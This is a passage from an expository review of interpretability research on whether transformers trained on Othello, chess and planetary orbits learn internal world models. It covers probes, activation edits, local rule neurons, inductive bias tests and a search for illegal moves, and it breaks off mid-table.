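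The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates what the network represents, because Garg trained his probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. The best nonlinear probe in the original study classified 98.3% of squares correctly. Measured from the same floor, that would close about nine tenths of the gap, if the test games were comparable.

The baseline score also depends on which rules the baseline includes. A classifier with a few rough rules for when discs turn would score above 80%, leaving a smaller gap between it and the network. The analysis therefore rules out that the probes decode only where players placed their discs, but not that they decode the result of a set of local rules that get most turned discs right.

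### Shared structure across the squares

The linear probe could read all 64 squares correctly even if the network stored them as 64 unrelated facts. The probe has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of a square and its content (mine, yours or empty). Nothing in it links the "mine" direction for E6 to the one for E7, or represents the two squares as neighbours.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with such links. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three contents, which all squares share. A linear map turns the network's activations into a matrix B. The probe then computes the score for content c on square s as

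score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe reached 99% accuracy using 52 numbers for each square and two for each possible content. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to the same size with singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the most important directions but doesn't separate squares from contents, reduced its accuracy to 85%. The division into squares and contents therefore captures a regularity that general compression misses, so the saving isn't just due to redundancy in the linear probe.

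The learned vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Some of this pattern could come from the games, since nearby discs often have related colours. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on real board positions encoded with random vectors instead of the network's activations. Distance then explained only 24% of the variation, and only 3% when they trained the probe on boards with random contents. The network thus appears to have learned something about which squares lie near each other, although it receives them as 60 unconnected tokens.

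Edits based on this probe left almost no errors, even when the researchers changed several squares at once, whereas the original study edited single squares. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself stores squares and contents separately. The experimenter has to choose this division before training the probe, and the network may compute with the 192 directions in some other way.

A world model must preserve the structure of what it models. The earlier probes dealt only with the contents of squares, and these results add evidence about the relations between them. The results do not explain how the network computes the contents, or why it represents squares that don't affect the next move.

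### Random games and championship games

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks trained on random games. Li and colleagues also examined which squares influence the championship network's choice of move. They edited the content of one square and recorded how much the probability of the network's original top choice fell. Repeating this for every square gives a map of the board, which they call a latent saliency map.

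For the network trained on random games, the squares with a large influence were almost exactly those that made the move legal: the enemy discs in the line and the player's own disc at the far end. The maps for the championship network highlighted these squares and many others. This is what one would expect if that network had learned something about good play, since a strong player's choice of move depends on much more of the board than the line that makes it legal.

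The network may use a square even if the square has a low value on such a map, because a move can stay legal after the square is edited. If a move turns over discs along two lines, it stays legal when an edit breaks one of them. If a line contains two enemy discs, changing the one farther from the new disc to the player's own colour also keeps the move legal, because the nearer one is still enclosed. For the championship network, the probe used to make the edits is wrong on about 10% of squares, so some of the scattered influence on its maps may come from imprecise edits rather than strategy.

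Probes also recover the board less accurately from the championship network, with a lowest error of 9.4% against 1.7% for the network trained on random games. The championship network makes many more illegal predictions too. But the two networks differ in the amount of training data as well as in strategy, since the one trained on random games had seen almost 180 times as many games. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that learning to predict good moves leads a network to represent less of the position.

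A lack of data probably explains the championship network's illegal moves better than the presence of strategy does. Yuan and Søgaard report that GPT-2 chose an illegal move 17.7% of the time after training on 20,000 championship games, and 26.8% of the time after training on the same number of random games. The other six models also made fewer errors with championship games at this size. With all the championship games, somewhat over 110,000, GPT-2's error rate was 5.6%, while with 200,000 random games it was still 13.6%.

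The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each model was tested on the kind of games it was trained on. Expert games resemble one another more than random games do, especially in the opening, so a legal continuation may be easier to find. The figures also measure the models' moves, not their internal board representations. Testing whether strategy makes those representations better or worse would require training networks on equal numbers of expert and random games and comparing their probe errors.

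## Whether the network learned general rules or many local shortcuts

Editing Othello-GPT's activations shows that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict legal moves, but not how it computes the board from the moves played. Two very different programs could do this. One applies the general rule for turning discs in all eight directions from each new disc. It needs only a few lines of code and works the same way on every square. The other combines thousands of local rules, each covering a handful of squares. Most of these rules are right most of the time, and combining them corrects their individual errors. If both programs get nearly every board right, a probe will score about equally well on both, and editing the represented board will change the predicted moves in much the same way.

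A network can therefore represent the board without computing it by a general procedure. The difference should show up in unusual positions, where rules fitted to the training games may fail, and in new tasks that depend on the board.

### Rules in single neurons

In 2024 a group of student researchers analyzed Othello-GPT to find out what kind of procedure it uses. Mitchell reports that they found many separate decision rules, each dealing with a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. A neuron in the first layer supports this rule by detecting whether the token B4 appeared earlier in the game record.

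The rule is a reasonable guess. Suppose Black has just played A4, so White moves next and "yours" means Black. If the move enclosed white discs on B4 and C4 against a black disc on D4, all three squares now hold black discs and the rule is right. But if Black played A4 to turn over discs in column A, while B4, C4 and D4 hold white discs and E4 is empty, nothing in row 4 turns over and the rule gets all three squares wrong. The students saw this neuron make such mistakes, which later layers corrected. The rule also covers only these squares, not the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The students conjectured that the network works out the colours by adding up many such rules, although they couldn't exclude a compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

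*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automated the search for neurons that follow rules. For each neuron in the feed-forward steps, the researchers trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the true state of the game. The questions could be about the contents of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped, with at most four questions in a row. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (about 45%). Many of these neurons respond when a move becomes legal along a particular line, such as a diagonal leading to H3.

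To check that the neurons do what their trees describe, the researchers chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal. When they set the neurons matching the first pattern to zero, the probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 in positions with only the first pattern and 0.031 in positions with only the second. The difference was clearer for near-total failures. Outside the middle of the board, the probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the first pattern, compared with 0.76% with the second. So the neurons contribute to the behaviour their trees describe. But in most positions the network still gives the move a substantial probability without them, so some other mechanism must also contribute. One candidate is a set of circuits that Maar described in 2025, which carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and don't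 follow local rules.

However, local rules are not necessarily shortcuts. One can write the rule for legal moves as a list of patterns, one for each combination of square, direction and number of enclosed enemy discs. The 60 playable squares have only 960 such patterns in total. A network with one neuron for each pattern would apply the rule case by case but without error, and a single layer of Othello-GPT has more than twice that many feed-forward neurons. The A4 rule is different because it leaves out information needed to decide whether discs turn over. The evidence for approximate shortcuts therefore comes mainly from the step that computes the board, and much less from the step that uses the board to find legal moves.

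The architecture also restricts which procedures the network can learn. A person replays a game by updating the previous board after each move. In a transformer, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for the current move and the moves before it. If the network completes the board after move 29 only at the fifth layer, it can't use that board to complete the next one until the sixth. Eight layers are therefore too few to chain together some sixty updates. The network has to assemble each board from partial results, and a large collection of local rules may be close to the best way to do that.

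### Mitchell's comparison with epicycles

Mitchell draws a sceptical conclusion from the evidence about local rules, even though the linear probes for "mine" and "yours" impressed her. She and several collaborators had tried to disprove that result and failed. She accepts that the network's representation of the board is causal and relevant to its task. In her view, a world model should also be abstract, or compressed, and should let a system answer questions without much work.

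Mitchell compares two ways of predicting the positions of the planets. With an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, people can answer many questions using one mechanism. Ptolemy made good predictions by adding epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. Mitchell writes that if the students' conjecture is right, Othello-GPT is closer to Ptolemy's astronomy than to the orrery. She concludes that there is still no strong evidence that language models have abstract world models. She also suggests that people form abstract models partly because they don't have enough memory and energy to store so many separate rules.

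Mitchell sees the network's inability to adapt easily to a ten-by-ten board as one sign that it lacks abstraction. But the network has no tokens for the extra squares, so even one that had learned a perfectly general rule would need more training to play there. The amount of training needed would be more informative than the initial failure. Her conclusion also depends on a conjecture that, she notes, had not been peer-reviewed as far as she knew.

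Quanta Magazine uses the parable of the blind men and the elephant to make the same point, that researchers look for a coherent Othello board and find disconnected parts of one. The parable fits how Othello-GPT computes the board better than it fits the result. The computation looks fragmented, but linear probes recover nearly the whole board from the network.

### Two records, one board

Experimenters can test for a general board-tracking procedure without looking at activations. If two records lead to the same board with the same player to move, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A network that works out the correct board and uses nothing else should therefore accept the same moves after both, while one that relies on regularities in the record may not.

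Vafa and co-authors tested Othello networks in 2024. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a network trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not show these failures.

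Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a network can score almost perfectly on legal moves and board probes while probably memorising statistics of its training sequences. The championship network that Li and colleagues trained is a poor example, because it scored clearly worse on both measures than the network trained on random games. The failures show that a network can play decently within familiar games despite having a poor model of the board, but they don't establish that a network with an accurate model would fail in the same way.

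### Teaching the network arbitrary facts about the board

A more demanding test is the inductive bias probe, with which Vafa and colleagues look for a world model in what a network learns next. For Othello it works as follows:

1. Assign each board state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on a small set of game records with these labels.
3. Collect its answers for other records.
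4. Repeat with new random labels and compare the answers for pairs of records.

A state outside the small training set has no correct label that the network could know, so the researchers don't score accuracy. They check whether the answers respect the states. With φ(x), as before, for the state that record x leads to, and m(x) for the answer of the fine-tuned network, the two measures are

R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

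D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

averaged over the random labellings. R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state. A network that answered 1 to everything would do perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. The published scores put a perfect learner at 1 and an uninformative one at 0.

Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with RNNs, LSTMs, Mamba and Mamba-2, which read tokens in order and carry a running summary forward. For each architecture, they fine-tuned one network already trained to predict Othello moves and another starting from random weights.

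| Othello network | R-IB, random weights | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, random weights | D-IB, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

After learning to predict moves, the transformer was no better at giving equal states equal answers (R-IB) and was worse at telling different states apart (D-IB), where its score fell by about 0.22. The other four networks improved on R-IB, so the training had taught them something about which records lead to the same state, but they also got worse on D-IB.

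On the same test with the five-position walker, the transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677, while the LSTM scored 0.782 and 0.921. Every network's top prediction was a legal step 100% of the time. Scores were higher with fewer positions, and the transformer consistently did worse than the architectures that carry a running summary.

If the networks don't generalise by board state, they may generalise by something coarser, such as the set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues split pairs of different states by whether both states had the same legal moves. Every network's answers were more alike for pairs that did. The networks therefore carry the next-token partition over to a new task, as one might expect after training that rewards only predicting the next token.

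They found the same tendency when they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, yet the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the true one. Random errors would probably preserve the legal moves less often, because changing even one disc can alter them. The errors seem to fall on the squares that matter least for which moves are legal next.

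Networks that scored better on the two measures also learned more easily to predict which player had more discs on the whole board or along its edges, and how the discs in the top half compared with those in the bottom half.

It is somewhat unclear how well these networks had learned Othello. The paper gives the share of top predictions that were legal as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, while Othello-GPT reached 99.99%. A network whose top prediction is illegal one time in ten may represent the board less accurately than the one Nanda and colleagues probed. Even so, incomplete training alone does not easily explain the transformer's fall in D-IB, because the comparison network had no training on Othello moves.

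### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to astronomy, where Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits before Newton explained them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means the predictions account for all the variation).

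The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which follows from the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The force predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. From the predictions of a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law in every sample.

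Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample, but the formulas may be weak evidence for this. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so if the force predictions are mostly noise, it will return a different formula for each sample. There is stronger evidence that the network, despite predicting orbits extremely well, did not learn to predict forces well from a small amount of force data.

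### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a failure afterwards might not reflect what the network contained before. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to test this objection. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe for the force to its activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated at 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the first probe's accuracy came partly from what the network had computed.

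Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the middle and later layers most, and that single neurons there tracked a planet's speed and distance less well afterward. The original training data covered stars of many masses, but the fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass. They argue that the network could lower its error on such uniform data with cruder cues and lose the quantities needed for the general law.

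Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, by making a network seem to have already learned something that it hadn't. In simulations of exploding stars, none of the networks had learned to predict the next state well, and a linear probe for the total internal energy failed, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, but only because the network learned to predict the energy from the new labels.

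These results show that the orbit network contained more information about force than its behaviour after fine-tuning suggested, but not that it contained Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation, and the formula fitted to the probe's output had a 1/r² term plus an unexplained remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. The researchers also didn't edit the activations to test whether the network uses the force to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues had instead asked whether training on orbits makes new tasks in physics easier to learn. A probe can find information that ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples fails to use.

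The network's input format made the physics harder to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the vectors for neighbouring intervals start out no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn from the data which positions are close together. The published network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The force depends on distance, which a network can't compute accurately without accurate positions.

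Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet and a star of fixed mass, and changed three things:

- They gave the network the coordinates as numbers instead of tokens.
- They added random noise to the earlier positions during training. Without it, small errors built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
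- They varied how many earlier positions the network could see.

With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With a context of only two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's equations determine the next position from two successive ones, so the researchers had supplied part of the physics themselves by limiting the context to two.

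The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions. It had learned Kepler's description, which is compact and correct for these orbits, so its lack of a precise representation of force doesn't mean that it had no world model. The model a network learns depends on the data it receives and how that data is presented, even when the same process generates it.

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found that another training choice, whether to show the network every intermediate state, had a large effect. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey a general rule, for example that "right" always undoes "left". They withheld 5% of the transitions from training, all of which could be inferred from the remaining transitions and the rule. When the training sequences showed every intermediate state, networks learned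 the transitions they had seen but performed no better than chance on the withheld ones. When the researchers hid the intermediate states, so that the network had to combine two actions internally, average accuracy on the withheld transitions rose to 96% for three kinds of rule. Still, networks never learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start. Accuracy also fell to 49% when a transition could be inferred only by first inferring another, although training on longer chains of actions raised this to 95%.

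This may help explain why the board is much easier to find in Othello-GPT than Newton's law is in the orbit network. An orbit record shows the position at every step, so the network can predict the next one by continuing a curve, whereas an Othello record lists only moves, which the network has to combine to determine the discs' colours. The comparison is loose, because the networks of Detkov and Thomson learned to output states, while Othello-GPT outputs only moves.

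### Rules as well as boards

If a network stores its rules only as reactions to particular squares, it might need a separate copy of everything for each version of the game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training transformers on mixtures of two games. All the networks predicted legal moves almost as well as possible. The researchers combined ordinary Othello with three variants:

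- In NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line.
- In DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear instead of turning over, and the starting layout and the rule for legal moves are different too.
- In Iago, the rules are those of Othello, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

The networks mostly used the same internal representation of the board for both games. A probe trained on one game's boards could edit the network's board for the other game nearly as well as that other game's own probe. For Iago, the probe directions of the two games looked unrelated (an average cosine similarity of 0.03), but after a rotation their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The layout the network learned therefore didn't depend on which token stood for which square.

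The same sequence of moves can be legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. For these sequences, Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that selects which rules apply. They pushed its activations in one direction or the other and measured how the network split probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Pushing one way raised ordinary Othello's share from 0.48 to 0.68, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.01. Doing the same to a neighbouring attention head had no effect.

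DelFlank differs so much from Othello that hardly any of its games stay legal under both sets of rules for long. The researchers expected about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to still be legal under both at move 10. On such games, probes read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. The network largely preserved its representation of the board that was far more likely to be correct, while its representation of the other deteriorated.

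A switch between rule sets is more organisation than one would expect if the networks had learned only unrelated responses to particular game records. But the switch could still be selecting between two collections of local heuristics. The networks had also seen 20 million games of each kind, so the experiment doesn't show that they could learn a new rule from a few examples, the kind of abstraction that Mitchell finds missing.

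To look for the rules in the original Othello-GPT, Cao and colleagues replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one. The illegal move placed a disc on an occupied square, enclosed nothing, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations after the move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which also identified the broken rule, was 78% accurate.

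The network did worst on occupied squares. This is odd if it checks moves against explicit rules, because a move to an occupied square is the easiest violation to detect from the list of moves.

The researchers also tried to detect violations without training a probe on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations move from one position in the record to the next, and found that this step tends to be unusually short at an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure correctly identified the illegal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 75% when they applied the measure to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features at a time from a large learned set.

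An illegal move detectably changes the network's activations, but this may not mean that the network represents the rule being broken. The network was trained only on legal games, so any illegal move is unfamiliar and may disturb the activations for that reason alone. Researchers could help separate these explanations by editing the activations towards one kind of violation and checking whether the network starts to predict moves that break only that rule. Cao and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

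## Chess: the position and the strength of the players

The most accurate internal boards described so far were found in networks trained on random Othello games. Chess has more complicated rules, and its online archives hold millions of games between real players, so researchers can use it to test whether a network also learns the position from purposeful play. Unlike random games, these games also depend on how strong the players are.

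### Asking where a piece can go

Toshniwal and colleagues tested board tracking without training a probe. Their notation gives a move's starting square before its destination, so they could append a starting square to a game record and take the network's next token as its prediction of where the piece on that square will move.

They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 85 million parameters on up to 200,000 games, then tested it on 1,000 records of 51 to 100 moves that did not appear in training. In one version of the test, they prompted the network with the square of the piece that moved next in the real game. In the other, they chose a different piece that had at least one legal move. They left out pawns, which have few options. The table gives the share of top predictions that were legal:

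| Training games | Piece that moved next | Another piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

With the largest training set, the network also predicted the destination that the player actually chose 52% of the time. Picking at random among the legal destinations would succeed about 20% of the time, so the network had learned something about which moves players prefer. This may explain the lower scores in the last column, where the prompt often names a piece that no sensible player would move. The training games contain few such moves.

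The network first learned how each kind of piece moves. With 15,000 training games, in 168 of the 1,000 tests it moved a piece in a way that kind of piece never moves. With 200,000 games, it did so once. Other errors fell more slowly. Moves through an occupied square fell from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12. When the prompt named another piece, 49 moves still left the king in check. To avoid this error, the network has to combine the locations of several pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that it may imitate the training games here instead of learning a general procedure.

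Giving the network less of the game record also reduced its accuracy. With 50,000 training games, limiting attention to the latest 50 tokens lowered the score for the piece that moved next from 92.9% to 86.0%. With 200,000 games, the drop was only about two percentage points.

### A network trained one character at a time

These tests examine only what the network predicts. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for the board in the activations. He trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess, about 120 times as many games as the Othello championship collection contains. Researchers had recovered the board only poorly from the network trained on that collection, and he suspected this was because the collection was small, not because people had played the games.

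The networks read games one character at a time, in the notation that players use, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". "Nf3" means a knight moves to f3. It doesn't include the knight's starting square, so a network has to infer from the earlier moves whether a knight can reach f3.

The smaller network has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. They made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored 46% and 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at roughly the level of a club beginner. All 100 games that Karvonen sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not repeating stored games. Playing well doesn't by itself show that a network considers later moves before choosing one.

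Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, six for the player to move and six for the opponent, which is the chess version of the mine/yours encoding. On new games, the best probes were correct on 99.1% of squares for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one. Probes on networks with random weights reached about 75%. Since each position has 64 squares, an accuracy of 99.6% means one wrong square in about every four positions.

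In the smaller network, accuracy peaked at the sixth of eight layers. The larger network reached a comparable accuracy only at the twelfth of its sixteen layers. It spread the calculation over twice as many layers and ended with a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

### Deleting a piece

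Karvonen tested whether the networks use their internal representation of the board by deleting pieces from it. For example, if a network's most probable move took the white pawn from c2 to c3, he subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, left the game record unchanged, and sampled five moves from the edited network. If the edit works, those moves should be legal on a board without the pawn.

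He repeated this for 5,000 positions. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it kept moving the deleted piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal.

The edit also changed which moves the network made with other pieces. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal on the altered board but illegal on the original, for example because a queen moved to the square that the deleted pawn had occupied. The unedited network almost never made such moves, since 99.9% of its moves were legal on the original board. Avoiding moves with the deleted piece could raise the share of moves that were legal on the altered board, but it would not explain these new moves by other pieces.

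Editing the chess board inside the network was less precise than the best edits in Othello. Deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the decoded board. Editing a single layer of the smaller network succeeded 85.5% of the time at the best middle layer, but only 7.7% at the first layer and 42.5% at the last.

Karvonen's results support the view that a lack of data, rather than the strategic play in its training games, limited the Othello championship network. A network can learn to represent the board accurately from human games if it is trained on enough of them.

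### Threats, pins and forks

A position also contains relations between pieces, such as which squares the opponent threatens. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labels, to look for both kinds of fact in the sixth layer of an eight-layer chess network.

The researchers first used 1,000 games to find features that indicated a particular piece on a particular square with at least 95% precision. They then reconstructed the boards of 1,000 other games from these features alone. The reconstruction had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.01 for the same method on a network with random weights. Much of the board can therefore be recovered even from features learned without the correct positions. Individual features often corresponded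 to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

The researchers did not score pieces still on their starting squares, because one can guess these from how far the game has progressed. Including them raised the score for first-layer features from 0.01 to 0.52, although that layer contains very little information about the board. The same effect probably explains part of the 75% that probes reach on random weights.

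They also trained linear probes for relations that matter in play. A pin is a situation in which a piece can't move without exposing its king to capture, and a fork is an attack on two or more valuable pieces at once. The F1 scores were:

| Fact about the position | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A pawn can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.00 |
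| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Probes also detected perfectly whether the player to move was in check, but this is weak evidence for a model of the position, because the notation marks a checking move with a plus sign. The result for en passant is more informative, because the notation does not show when this capture is available. It is legal for only one turn, after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside one's own pawn.

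The network may represent pins and forks despite the weak results, either in a form that a linear probe can't read or in another layer. It rarely makes an illegal move, so it must handle most pins somehow, but it could do so with rules for common cases. Some autoencoder features did generalise across different squares. One was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood.

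### The strength of the players

The players' strength isn't part of the board position or the rules of chess, and Karvonen's networks were never given the Elo ratings that Lichess calculates from players' results. Estimating strength could still help the networks predict moves, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

Suppose that in some position 80% of strong players retreat an attacked bishop, and only 30% of weak players do. If both groups are equally common, a network that can't distinguish them does best to give the retreat a probability of 55%. A network that can tell from the earlier moves which group the player probably belongs to will do better on average. If s stands for the player's strength, and if strength and the position are all that matters for the next move, the best prediction is

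p(move | record) = Σₛ p(s | record) · p(move | position, s)

The position determines which moves are legal, but it isn't enough to predict which legal move a person will make. If two records lead to the same position, but one contains careful play and the other a series of blunders, the best predictions for the next move can differ. The players' strength is therefore a latent variable that helps predict the next move in human games, though it would be useless for predicting random ones. A network that represents strength has learned something it needs to predict human moves, in addition to the rules and the state of the board.

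Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 points for a network with random weights. Most ratings in the data lie between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method can come fairly close. He then trained probes to classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050, which gives results that are easier to interpret. The best probes were 90.5% accurate for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller one, against about 70% for random weights. This task excludes the mid-rated players who make up most of the data, so the results show that the networks distinguish weak from strong players, but not that they estimate ratings precisely.

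Accuracy for player strength was highest at the last layer, later than for the board. Karvonen suggests that the networks compute the position and candidate moves in parallel with the player's strength, and that the strength estimate then affects the choice among those moves in the final layers.

### Adding a skill vector

If the networks use their estimate of strength, changing it should change how well they play. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by high-rated players and over 2,000 games by low-rated players, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

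v = (average for strong players) − (average for weak players)

He then added a multiple of this skill vector to the activations at several layers for every character in the record, or subtracted it to weaken the play. He chose the multiple so that more than 98% of moves stayed legal. Each network played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of Stockfish. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates, with draws counted as half:

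| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The reported improvement of "up to 2.6 times" is the larger network's rise from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. From the normal starting position, the same network gained less than three percentage points.

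Karvonen's explanation is that the network predicts moves that match the apparent strength of the players. After 20 random moves, the players look very weak, so the network predicts more weak moves. He applied the strength probe to 4,000 games that started this way, and it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. On this account, the vector corrects the network's estimate of the players' strength and restores ability the network already had, rather than teaching it to play better. From a normal start there is little ability to restore, which fits the small gain.

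The large losses when he subtracted the vector are weaker evidence than the gains. Many disturbances to a network's activations would make it play worse, even if most of its moves stayed legal, but few arbitrary ones would make it play better.

### What the probe for strength may be reading

The game records don't include ratings, so any estimate of strength has to come from the moves. The probe could be using a count of the errors already made, the choice of opening, or signs of poor play in the current position, such as exposed kings. The 70% accuracy on random weights shows that some clues are available without training the network. Karvonen also found that these probes improved in deeper layers of the untrained networks, but could not explain why.

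In the games with random openings, no weak player made the opening moves, so the probe must respond to something besides the properties of real players. It may respond to bad moves, or to positions unlike those in the training data.

A representation derived from past errors could still be an estimate of strength, since a human spectator judges an unknown player in the same way. But the network must also use this evidence to predict later moves in new positions. Adding the skill vector improved later moves even though the bad opening stayed in the record, which suggests that it does. However, the vector is the average difference between two groups of games, so it includes everything else that distinguishes them, such as their openings and typical positions. After a random opening, adding the vector may also mark the game as a normal one for the later layers, which would improve play without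 representing strength.

Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by comparing game records that reach the same position through moves of different quality. If the probe's output and the predicted moves still differed in the expected direction, the network could not be relying on the position alone. Comparing the skill vector with a vector that separates ordinary games from random ones would show how much of the gain comes from making the game look normal.

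### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

A network that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time in ordinary games may still fail in positions that ordinary games rarely reach. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) introduces a method that searches for such failures. The paper calls a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal game record. Checking every record is impossible, but a single counterexample proves that a network is not sound.

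To find one, a program plays White against the network. For each legal move it could make, the program measures how much probability the network would give to illegal replies, and it plays the move with the highest total. The network replies with its most probable move, and the process repeats. The program wins if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 12 layers and 86 million parameters each, combining six sets of games with four training objectives. The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the network to give equal probability to every legal token, which teaches the rules more directly. The other two add a linear probe that has to report the board and train it together with the network. For each network, the program started from 1,000 different openings of 10 moves taken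 from the training games. The table gives its success rates for the version that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, next to the share of legal moves in ordinary games:

| Training games | Legal in ordinary games (next token) | Next token | All legal tokens | Next token + board | All legal tokens + board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
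| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 96.7% | 99.5% | 91.1% |
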